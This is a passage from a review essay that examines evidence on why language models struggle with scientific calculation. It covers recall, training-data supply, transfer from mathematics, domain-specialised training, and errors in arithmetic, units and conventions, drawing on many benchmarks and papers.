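Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude from the 63 pairs out of 69 that reasoning on short science problems works mainly as an extended search for knowledge.

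### What chance alone would produce

Supporting that conclusion requires knowing how often gains would occur on only one problem if they had nothing to do with knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues do not calculate this baseline, but readers can do so from their published counts.

Five comparisons on 144 pairs make at most 720 pair comparisons. Each pair has two problems, so there are at most 1,440 opportunities for a gain. There were 75 gains, counting two for each of the six pairs with gains on both problems. The rate of gains, g, is therefore 75/1,440, or 5.2%.

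Suppose that gains strike the two problems in a pair independently. The chance of a gain on both is g², and the chance of a gain on exactly one is 2g(1 − g). Among pairs with any gain, the share with a gain on only one problem is

2g(1 − g) / (2g(1 − g) + g²) = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g) ≈ 97%.

So 91% is slightly less than chance would produce. Chance would also produce gains on both problems in about two pairs, but six pairs had them.

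We should therefore expect a high p_know whenever gains are rare, whatever their cause. For example, a reasoning mode might supply no facts but make each step slightly more reliable, so that it corrects the answers to a random 5% of problems. Nearly all of these corrections would affect only one problem in a pair, and p_know would attribute about 97% of them to knowledge.

The surplus of shared gains does not prove that reasoning improves a general procedure. Four of the six come from a single comparison, between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Abdaljalil and colleagues also matched the problems in each pair for difficulty, so a stronger model could correct both failures simply because the problems were about equally hard.

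The result does not depend on the responses that failed or broke off early. For the three main comparisons, Abdaljalil and colleagues repeated their analysis using only problems where both versions gave a valid response. This left 758 problems and 38 gains, spread over 36 pairs. The rate of gains is 5.0%, which again gives a chance level of about 97%, compared with the observed 94%.

None of the statistical tests that Abdaljalil and colleagues ran addresses this point. They describe the 77.8% for QwQ-32B as "well above chance" but do not give a chance level. One of their tests randomly swaps the source and target labels to check whether gains favour the original or the generated problems. They note that swapping the labels cannot change p_know. They do concede that p_know is an upper limit on the role of knowledge, because a better procedure might correct the answer to only the harder problem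 in a pair.

Many of the gains may also be noise. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B produced 21 gains and 20 losses, which are problems the model got right only without reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 8 gains and 9 losses. Reasoning barely changed how many problems these two models solved, though it changed which ones. The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini showed 16 gains and 87 losses.

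The format adds more noise. In 103 of the 144 pairs, the questions are multiple choice with four options, so a lucky guess can produce a gain on one problem. An error in the answer key can do the same. One pair asks for the probability that a sample average falls within a range, first for oxygen intake on a treadmill and then for the concentration of salt solutions. The key gives 0.6247 for both, which is right for the treadmill, but the correct answer for the salt solutions is about 0.878, so a model that solves both problems correctly gets credit for only one. Both problems also need the same statistical formula and no chemistry, although the problems in a pair are supposed to draw on different knowledge.

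A better test would run each version of a model many times on every problem, estimate how much reasoning improves its success rate on each, and check whether the improvements on paired problems are correlated. It would also use newer models, since those in IsoSci date from 2024 and 2025. IsoSci gives little evidence either way about whether recall is the main obstacle.

### Formula sheets for newer models

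If recall held back the strongest models, a formula sheet should raise their scores substantially. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested this with calculations about the heating of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The test has 420 questions based on a graduate textbook. For each question, a search program picked the most relevant entries from a library of 847 equations and physical limits, each listed with the conditions when it applies, and added them to the prompt. The scores below are out of 100 and reflect the quality of the working as well as the final answer. The last column shows how much of the gap to full marks the equations closed.

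| Model | Without equations | With equations | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 | 57.3 | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 18% |

Weak models gained more points, as in KRUX, but they also had more to gain. All six models recovered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the points they had been missing, so most of the lost points had some other cause. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to arithmetic mistakes and misread quantities.

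Even that fraction may overstate the role of recall. The library draws on the same textbook as the questions, and the listed conditions help a model choose which law applies as well as remember it. Zheng and colleagues also found similar gains from a prompt with no equations, a seven-step checklist that told models, for example, to justify each formula and check that the result is plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 7.2 points from the checklist and 7.6 from the equations, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 6.1 and 4.9. The checklist mostly raised the marks for stating assumptions, checking plausibility and interpreting results, and barely changed those for choosing the right formula, so a higher score on this test does not always mean more correct answers.

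In some failures, the wording of the question seems to have led the model to recall the wrong formula. One problem concerns gas injected through a vehicle's porous wall into the air flowing past it, and two models answered it with genuine formulas from other fields. Claude Opus 4.5 treated it as a fuel injector problem and used a formula for flow through an orifice. GLM-5 recalled Darcy's law, which describes groundwater seeping through soil.

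In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing a science problem with the mathematics inside it, a comparison that IsoSci lacks. They rewrote engineering problems in several versions. One changes the numbers and setting, to reduce the chance that a model has seen the problem before. Another adds the necessary formulas, constants and definitions. A third removes the engineering and leaves a mathematics problem.

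On problems with several steps, Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points when it was given the formulas and another 15.5 when the problem was restated as pure mathematics. For this small model, missing knowledge and trouble turning a description into equations seem to have lowered the score by about the same amount. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.4 and 2.5 points from the two changes. It already solved more than 80% of the original problems, so it had less room to improve, but its small gains suggest that neither recall nor translation into mathematics lowered its score much. Some of the problems come from general mathematics tests such as GSM8K, so the difference may be larger in more specialised engineering.

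Recall matters more when the fact is a measured value that a model cannot derive. *ThermoQA* (2026) has 293 questions on engineering thermodynamics, some of which require properties of water and steam that engineers normally look up in tables. Models that scored above 97% on ordinary steam-table values dropped to between 45% and 90% on water above its critical point, where liquid and gas are no longer distinct and properties change sharply with temperature and pressure. Only ten questions cover this region, so the exact figures are uncertain. The ranking of the six models also changed between looking up values, where Gemini scored highest (97.9%), and analysing whole engine cycles, where Claude Opus did (93.6%). The test did not give models software that calculates these properties. Doing so would show how many of the errors in the longer problems begin with a wrong value.

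Background material had a larger effect on the corrected version of SciCode, where GPT-5.5 scored 25 points lower without an expert's notes. The notes can supply a formula that a model fails to recall, but they may also specify the intended method and definitions. The 25-point difference is therefore too large to use as an estimate of how much failed recall lowers scores.

KRUX and the formula sheets also make recall easier than it is in practice, because someone else has already selected the relevant facts. A model with a search tool has to work out which facts it is missing, search for them and recognise them. On TheoPhysEval, web search helped no agent solve more than three extra problems out of 50, and on the black-string problem two agents used published formulas unchanged when they should have adapted them.

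## Training data and transfer from mathematics

A model that can recall the right formula may still have had little practice using it. One common explanation for lower science scores is that developers can give models far more practice in mathematics, where a program can check the answers to many problems. Kuleshov and colleagues suggested a related cause, that the internet holds more formal mathematics than physics.

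A subject can have plenty of text but few checkable problems, so a shortage of scientific text and a shortage of checkable science problems need separate evidence. Either shortage would matter less if training on mathematics also made models better at science. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement in one subject caused by training on another.

### Learning from checked answers

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Many later use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each problem needs a correct reference answer and a grader that can recognise a match, but it doesn't need a worked solution for the model to copy.

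A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, give the formula. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not, and its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The training program then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages.

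The formula works the same way when the reference solution is wrong. In the problem of the star behind the dust, the correct distance is 63 parsecs, but a solver who ignores the dust gets 100. If the reference solution gives 100 and two of eight attempts ignore the dust, those two get +1.73 and the six correct attempts get −0.58, so the model learns to ignore the dust.

Rare matches have the strongest effect. If a share p of the attempts match the reference solution, each match gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is +2.65 for one match in eight. If no attempt matches, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong reference solution therefore does no direct harm until the model makes the same mistake.

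Random grading errors do less damage. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a right answer still earns more on average (0.9) than a wrong one (0.1), though the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Experts have found wrong reference solutions in many science tests. If training problems have similar defects, models learn mistakes from some of their science practice.

### The supply of checkable problems

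Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 training problems in six areas, from existing public collections. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, they counted how many problems were left after they selected the reliable ones. The table shows three of the areas.

| Area | Problems collected | After removing duplicates and unsuitable problems | After filtering by difficulty | Share kept |
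|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 162,300 | 118,200 | 54,400 | 34% |
| Programming | 32,100 | 23,700 | 18,100 | 56% |
| Science | 232,000 | 31,700 | 3,600 | 1.6% |

Science started with the most problems and ended with the fewest. The shortage was evidently of usable problems, not of questions about science.

For the last filter, Cheng and colleagues had a weak model and a strong model attempt each problem 16 times. They dropped problems that the weak model nearly always solved and those that the strong model never solved. They also dropped problems where the weak model did better than the strong one, because these often had wrong reference solutions. They suspect that the weak model had memorised the wrong answers in earlier training.

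The number of science problems fell partly because of the team's choices. They considered the science questions and their grading less reliable than in mathematics, so they kept a science problem only if the strong model's success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's. They also capped some categories by random sampling. A program with rules for algebra and notation checked the mathematics answers. Science answers came in too many forms for such rules, so the team used a small judge model instead.

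*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, also found mathematics well supplied. It looked for published training sets, methods, models and benchmarks for reasoning models in 28 disciplines, and scored the disciplines by number of publications rather than number of problems. Mathematics and computer science were among the highest scorers. However, any count above six received the top score, so the scores cannot show how much larger the supply is in mathematics than in, say, astronomy.

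Even in mathematics, a model has fewer problems left to learn from as it improves. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 12,000 competition problems. Within 50 training steps, more than half of the problems it attempted were ones it solved on all eight tries, and this share later settled at around 75%. When every attempt at a problem is correct, every advantage is zero, so the model could still learn from only about 3,000 problems. A subject with 3,600 usable problems would reach a shortage much sooner.

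### How much science text models read

Several teams have published figures on scientific text, though none has measured how much physics, chemistry and astronomy a leading model reads in pretraining.

The largest datasets labelled as mathematics contain more than 100 billion tokens. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes one with 133 billion tokens from web pages. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) lists MegaMath-Web, a rewritten web collection of about 176 billion tokens, under the heading of science. By comparison, *PhysBERT* (2024) reports that the 1.25 million physics papers on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, contain about 6.1 billion words, or about 8 billion tokens at a typical four tokens to three words. *INDUS* (2024) reports 32.7 billion tokens from a NASA-backed library that covers astronomy, physics and general science.

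These figures compare web pages with research papers, which makes science text look scarcer than it is. Physics also appears on web pages, including many in the mathematics sets. When a language model sorted 150,000 documents from Nemotron-CC-Math by topic, most were about mathematics, and much of the rest covered subjects such as physics, statistics and chemistry. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) found that only 61.9% of the documents in FineMath 3+, a popular mathematics set, were classed as mathematics, and that physics was common among the rest.

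The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *SciDFM* (2024) breaks down the training text of a model built for science. The text includes about 36 billion tokens of mathematics and 18 billion of chemistry, but nearly all the chemistry comes from PubChem Compound, a database of chemical compounds that covers many molecular structures but offers no practice with titrations. Another 219 billion tokens come from scientific papers and books that the breakdown does not divide by subject, so readers cannot tell from it how much physics or astronomy the model was trained on.

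The claim that models see too little science text is therefore an inference. It may be true of the leading models, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

### Reinforcement learning on one subject and testing on another

Cheng and colleagues measured transfer by training separate copies of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on each of Guru's six areas, using 3,000 problems per area. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another area. Scores in logic, tables and predicting what a program will do improved mainly with training in the same area.

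Training on other areas raised scores on easier competition mathematics, but much less on the harder 2024 AIME. If the same holds for science, practice in mathematics would help with textbook science before it helped with research problems.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on all of Guru and compared them with models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics. At 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the Guru model scored 40.8% on GPQA-Diamond, and the mathematics-focused Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 37.6%. At 32 billion parameters, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher, with 55.7% against 50.6%. This larger Open-Reasoner-Zero also scored much higher on AIME, so its training may have been better overall. Still, a model can do well on science questions after reinforcement learning that mostly used mathematics.

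In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer from mathematics to science. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They tested mathematics with MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and science with GPQA.

| Training problems | Mathematics test, before and after | Science test, before and after |
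|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6%, 66.3% | 10.7%, 19.6% |
| Science | 41.8%, 62.6% | 9.6%, 36.9% |
| Logic | 36.4%, 60.6% | 8.1%, 21.5% |
| Puzzles | 40.2%, 58.4% | 10.7%, 29.2% |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. The science score rose by 27 points after training on science problems but by only 9 after training on mathematics.

The science scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing on this multiple-choice test would score 25%, but all the models started at around 10%, probably because they failed to give answers in a form that the grader could read. After training on mathematics, the model still scored below 25%. The science problems in the training set were all multiple choice, so they also taught the model how to answer this kind of test. Some of the 27-point gain must come from that practice rather than from better science.

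Results from *Composition-RL* support this reading. Xu and colleagues trained the same base model on mathematics alone, and it scored 43.7% on GPQA-Diamond, higher than any score Yang and colleagues report for science, even after science training. The two teams used different prompts and limits on response length, and may have used different parts of GPQA. These differences seem to affect scores more than the choice of training subject does.

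Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in turn. In their final evaluation, training on mathematics alone gave 82.8% on the mathematics test, and training on science alone gave 38.3% on the science test. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% and 40.8%. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training removed almost half of what the model had gained from science. Training on logic or puzzles after science lowered the science score by less than one percentage point.

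Training on mathematics problems may have made the model less likely to choose a lettered option, which would lower its score without any loss of scientific skill. Yang and colleagues do not test this and acknowledge that their study does not explain the effect. Training on mathematics first raised the science score by 2.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The two teams also disagree about what base models were trained on. Cheng and colleagues class science as common in pretraining data because it benefited from training on other subjects. Yang and colleagues conjecture that Qwen3-4B-Base was pretrained on less science than mathematics because science benefited less. Neither team measured how much text there was on each subject. If transfer is the only evidence for the amount of text, using that amount to explain transfer would be circular.

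### Combining physics and mathematics in one problem

Xu and colleagues got more from existing problems by making one problem depend on the answer to another. For example, a physics problem might ask for the final speed of a car that accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds, which is 12 m/s, and a mathematics problem might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The combined problem asks for the sum from 1 to Y, where Y is 2 less than the car's final speed in metres per second. The answer is 55, and a model is unlikely to reach it without first getting the speed right.

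Combining problems in this way makes a physics answer as easy to check as a mathematics answer. The grader checks only the final number, which depends on the physics. Xu and colleagues examined responses to combined problems and found that a model reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value in only 0.43% of cases. The method requires the physics problem to have a single numerical answer, so it cannot fix problems with vague wording or a wrong reference solution.

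The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base in five ways that allow a comparison. The mathematics column is an average over four competition-level tests.

| Training problems | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 16.6% | 43.7% | 58.6% |
| Mathematics and physics, mixed | 14.1% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| Mathematics, then physics | 17.7% | 45.2% | 61.4% |
| Physics combined with mathematics | 21.6% | 46.6% | 62.7% |
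| Mathematics combined with mathematics | 20.2% | 46.3% | 61.4% |

Combined physics and mathematics problems worked better than both simpler ways of adding physics, but the last row shows that most of the improvement came from combining problems, whatever their subject. Pairs of mathematics problems raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 2.6 points, and pairs that included physics raised it by 2.9. Their advantage over the mathematics pairs was slightly larger on MMLU-Pro.

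In another run, Xu and colleagues used 10,000 problems from several sciences. The model scored 49.8% on GPQA-Diamond when trained on the problems in combination, compared with 44.9% when trained on them separately. This larger gain suggests that a team with few science problems can partly make up for the shortage by reusing them.

Mixing subjects worked less well here than teaching mathematics first, but Yang and colleagues got their best science scores from mixtures. Both teams used the same base model, so the best order probably depends on the problems and tests. Both also measured science mainly with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough substitute for scientific calculation.

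### Mathematics or science examples for fine-tuning

The clearest evidence against a simple shortage comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Li and colleagues used this method to produce the reasoning-trained Qwen and Llama models in their KRUX experiments. Their training data was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, in one set of about 462,000 examples from competition mathematics and another of about 512,000 on science and technology from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They tested the models on SciReas, which combines questions from ten existing science benchmarks, and on SciReas-Pro, a harder subset.

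| Examples used | Qwen, SciReas | Qwen, SciReas-Pro | Llama, SciReas | Llama, SciReas-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 14.0% | 31.3% | 11.7% |
| Science and technology | 40.5% | 16.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| Mathematics | 42.0% | 18.2% | 35.5% | 17.0% |
| Both | 42.8% | 21.1% | 38.6% | 16.5% |

Training on mathematics examples raised Qwen's science score by 4.9 points, while training on a slightly larger set of science examples raised it by 3.4. If a lack of science examples had been the main obstacle, the science set should have helped more.

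The comparison favours mathematics in some ways. SciReas includes mathematics questions, and one of its ten benchmarks gives equal weight to olympiad mathematics and olympiad physics. The answers in the mathematics examples had also been checked, while the science examples came from forum discussions. The result may mean that models learn more from checked examples than from unchecked ones, which would be consistent with a shortage of checkable science problems.

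The advantage also disappears on some tests. On GPQA, science examples beat mathematics examples by about two points for Qwen and three for Llama. GPQA depends heavily on specialist knowledge, which competition mathematics cannot supply. Across all of SciReas, Llama gained about equally from each set and most from the two combined, though combining them also doubled the number of examples.

These results suggest that training on mathematics teaches models general reasoning habits that carry over to science, while science examples add knowledge required for some questions. The results come from small models from 2024, whereas a leading developer can pay specialists to write science problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, which shows that any shortage of physics data did not prevent it from solving research-level calculations.

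### Training on the literature of one science

If a model lacks knowledge of a science, training it on that science's literature should help. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested this in materials science, using 330 multiple-choice problems from recent academic and industrial research. Each problem describes a real study, and the model must predict the result or draw a conclusion from the evidence.

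Chen and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on 10.94 billion tokens, mostly from 2.13 million papers about composites and two-dimensional materials, then fine-tuned it on 133,000 examples, 23,000 of them about materials. The model's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, level with GPT-6 Astra's 53.7% (plus or minus about five points).

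This result is appealing partly because reasoning alone often cannot settle such questions. In one problem about carbon fibres in a plastic, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all explained why a stronger bond between fibre and plastic need not make a stronger material, but only GPT-6 Sol chose the outcome the researchers had measured.

Chen and colleagues added two techniques to ordinary training. One gave more weight to text that helped with problems linking different scales, such as fibres and whole components. The other trained separate parts of the model for different scales. On a much smaller model, these techniques added only 0.3 and 2.5 points to the FrontierMat score. If they helped the larger model about as much, most of its 18.7-point gain came from ordinary training on materials text and examples.

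The scoring may explain some of the gain. Most of the problems have more than one correct option. A response that leaves out a correct option still gets half marks, but one that includes any wrong option gets nothing. Most general models chose all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems, while the specialised model did so on only 5%. It may have learned to choose fewer options, in addition to learning more materials science.

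The same training raised the model's score on MatSciBench, a set of problems from university textbooks, from 58.4% to 72.4%, which is some evidence of broader learning. It made no difference on a test where the original model already scored 94.8%. Chen and colleagues kept FrontierMat's problems and answers out of the training data, but both FrontierMat and the training papers lean heavily towards composites, so the gain may be smaller for other materials.

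FrontierMat supports the idea that models lack knowledge found in specialist papers. It is weaker evidence about scientific calculation, because most of its questions ask which result a study found rather than ask the model to calculate a number.

Specialised training looks less useful for astronomy calculations. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, tested general and specialised models on problems from the 2017 to 2026 US astronomy olympiads. A judge model marked each response as correct, partly correct or wrong, with half marks for partly correct ones. These are the results on the 204 problems without images:

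| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 65.4% |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 12.0% |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 10.0% |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | Astronomy | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 1.7% |

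AstroSage 70B scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model to begin with, so the gap does not measure the effect of specialisation. Lama and colleagues make the same point and say that their study is not a definitive test of training on one subject.

A fairer comparison is with general models of similar size, and here the benefits are small. AstroSage 70B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 7 points, and AstroSage 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 8. AstroLLaMA scored 4 points below its general counterpart. The gain for AstroSage 8B is doubtful, because the version of Llama 3.1 8B used appears not to have been trained to follow instructions. AstroSage 8B scored 2 points below Llama 3 8B Instruct.

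On these olympiad problems, GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third of the size of AstroSage 70B, matched it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same responses, GPT-OSS 20B led 48.8% to 36.3%. Ferdinan and colleagues, by contrast, write that specialised models often beat much larger general ones, and they give AstroSage 70B as an example of the trend towards specialisation.

The type of question may explain why training on scientific literature worked so much better in materials science. Papers on composites often report the kind of result tested in FrontierMat. Astronomy papers rarely work through exercises like those in an olympiad, so training on many of them may give a model little practice in calculating. In a sample of responses, Lama and colleagues found some that began with the right physical relation but did not finish the derivation, and others with mistakes in algebra, units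 or constants. Training on more astronomy text would not obviously correct such mistakes, but practice on problems with checked answers might.

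## Arithmetic, units and conventions

Researchers often count mistakes in arithmetic, units and conventions together, but they have different causes and remedies. The star behind the dust, for example, is 63 parsecs away. A solver who calculates 10^0.8 as 5.3 has made an arithmetic error. One who finds the distance in light-years, 206, but reports it as 206 parsecs has made a unit error. Conventions matter if the question asks for the star's "distance modulus" instead. Some astronomers define this as m − M, which is 5, and others remove the effect of the dust first, which gives 4, so either answer is correct unless the question defines the term.

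### Arithmetic

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) give a high estimate of the role of arithmetic in *PhysUniBench*, a set of 3,304 undergraduate physics problems with diagrams. They attribute 61.8% of errors to calculation, but the figure covers only 212 wrong answers that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave to open-ended mechanics problems. Graduate-level physicists sorted these answers into four categories with the help of an AI labelling tool, and an answer could have two labels.

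| Category | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 61.8% |
| Faulty reasoning | 17.9% |
| Misunderstood problem | 16.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.7% |

"Calculation" covers symbolic algebra as well as numbers, so the share due to arithmetic alone must be smaller. The choice of problems also favours slips. Before sorting the problems, the team had another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, try each one 16 times. They dropped the problems it always solved and turned those it never solved into multiple-choice questions. The open-ended set therefore consists of problems that this model solved on some attempts but not others, as one would expect if it knew the method but carried it out unreliably. GPT-4o scored about as well on the set (31%) as Qwen2.5-VL-72B (33%), so many of its failures probably also come from unreliable execution.

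GPT-4o has a very different profile on graduate-level problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*, tested models on 520 calculation problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. They then asked GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers, including its own. These are the counts for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025:

| Kind of error | GPT-4o | o3 |
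|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept or physical model | 294 | 147 |
| Mathematics or logic | 110 | 116 |
| Misunderstood task | 12 | 15 |
| Notation | 2 | 9 |
| Units or dimensions | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 426 | 296 |

Mathematics and logic account for 26% of GPT-4o's labels here, compared with 62% for calculation in PhysUniBench. The subject, difficulty, categories and labellers all differ, so neither figure applies to the model in general. On the theory papers of the astronomy olympiad, where former contestants marked the working by hand, models lost very few marks for calculation errors.

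These counts may be unreliable. Physicists judged that o3 answered fewer than 30% of the CMPhysBench problems correctly, which means it got more than 360 wrong, but GPT-4o assigned only 296 labels. The rows for o3-mini and o4-mini are also identical in seven of eight columns, which looks like a copying mistake.

A code interpreter handles the arithmetic by letting a model write a short program, run it and read the result. For the star, the program would multiply 10 by 10^0.8 and return 63.1 parsecs. A program can also solve equations numerically or, with an algebra package, rearrange formulas. But it evaluates whatever formula the model gives it, so if the model has left out the dust, the program returns 100 parsecs instead of 63.1.

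Wang and colleagues recommend such tools based on the PhysUniBench results, but they did not test them. GPT-4o solved 27.8% of the open-ended mechanics problems. If the 212 answers were typical, a tool that corrected every calculation error would have raised the model's score to at most about 72%, or about 66% if every answer with two labels had a second mistake that the tool could not fix. Calculation could therefore have been a large part of the shortfall for a model of that generation.

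Arithmetic errors cannot explain much of the gap for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 90% and 95% without tools when Ansari and colleagues ran it on the corrected versions of PHYBench, UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. Even if arithmetic had caused every remaining failure, it would have lowered the scores by only 5 to 10 points. The team also looked at 45 questions, across all six corrected tests, that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. They do not list arithmetic slips among the recurring problems, which were answering a related question, overlooking cases that the question allows, and applying a valid result where it does not hold.

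Strong models have also become good at noticing wrong arithmetic. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school-level word problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, the steps included a deliberate arithmetic error, such as 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and gave the wrong answer. Given a similar error, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo, recalculated and got the problem right. Each model was given 100 problems with an arithmetic error and another 100 in which the steps switched to a different unit.

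| Model | Change in score after a wrong sum | Change in score after a switch of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 points | −33 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −6 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 |

### Units

Converting units was once hard for language models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *NUMCoT*, asked them questions such as how many days and hours there are in 4 days, 387 hours and another 81 days (101 days and 3 hours). ChatGPT got 48% of the English questions right when it answered directly, and 80% when the prompt included examples worked step by step. It got 76% when that prompt also gave the conversion factors, so it seems to have had more trouble carrying out the conversion than remembering that a day has 24 hours.

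By 2025, few of the errors language models made in graduate-level physics were labeled as unit errors. In CMPhysBench, only 4 of o3's 296 error labels were for units or dimensions. Across the 17 models analyzed, such labels made up 49 of about 6,500, or less than 1%, and no model had more than six.

The format of the test may explain some of this, because a model that answers with a formula doesn't have to convert units such as grams to kilograms. Wang and colleagues describe numerical answers as prevalent in CMPhysBench, but they asked every model for a formula that uses only the symbols in the question, and the three problems they print with models' responses all have formulas as answers. The low count is therefore good evidence that o3 rarely wrote equations with mismatched dimensions, but weaker evidence about how well it converts units.

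Some trouble with units also went under other headings. One CMPhysBench problem asks how high a liquid rises between the plates of a charged capacitor. The reference solution is

h = (ε − 1)E² / (8πρg),

where ε is the liquid's dielectric constant, E the electric field, ρ the density and g the acceleration due to gravity. This is in Gaussian units, an older system that many theorists still use. DeepSeek-V3 answered in SI units, the modern standard:

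h = ε₀(ε − 1)E² / (2ρg).

The energy density of an electric field in empty space is E²/8π in Gaussian units and ε₀E²/2 in SI units, so the two formulas give the same height. DeepSeek-V3 broke the rules by using ε₀, which was not on the list of allowed symbols, but its physics was right. It received 36.5 points out of 100, and the error analysis labelled the answer a conceptual and mathematical mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also received 36.5 points for a height twice the correct one.

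Aravindan and Kejriwal altered solutions by inserting numerically correct conversions into a unit that nobody had asked for, so their experiment tests something narrower than the ability to convert units. In one problem, a man washes four windows in 10 minutes, and the task is to find how many minutes he needs for 64. The original solution reaches 160 minutes, and the altered one reaches 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o-mini worked out the 160 minutes again, converted them back to seconds without comment and answered 9,600. In another problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 10,800 seconds as an incorrect value for three hours, although it is correct, then continued in minutes and reached the right answer.

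GPT-4o-mini found the right length of time but reported it in the wrong unit. In a chain of calculations, that can be as harmful as a wrong conversion, because the next step may use 9,600 as a number of minutes. But the drops in score probably overstate the weakness. Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many of the questions only ask "how long" something takes. For those questions, 9,600 seconds is a correct answer, and the marking rejects it because it compares only the numbers. This may account for some of GPT-5.2's eight-point drop.

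### Conventions

The CritPt question about a magnetic lattice has no single answer because it leaves a convention unstated. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb and each interacts with three neighbours. The solver must find the lowest energy to three decimal places, with the strength of every interaction, J, set to 1, but the question doesn't include the formula for the energy.

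Physicists describe a spin in two common ways. Pauli matrices, written σ, have the values +1 and −1 when someone measures them. Spin operators, written S, are half as large, with values of +½ and −½. Each term in the energy multiplies two neighbouring spins, so

−J S S = −J (σ/2)(σ/2) = −¼ J σσ.

Using spin operators instead of Pauli matrices makes every term, and therefore the total, a quarter as large. A solver who uses Pauli matrices can correctly get −12 while one who uses spin operators correctly gets −3, and no reasonable tolerance would accept both. The question also asks how many states share the lowest energy. That number is the same either way, because multiplying all the energies by ¼ does not change which are equal. Ansari and colleagues treat the ambiguity as a fault in the question. They repaired it by writing out the energy with Pauli matrices, which settles both the factor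 and the sign.

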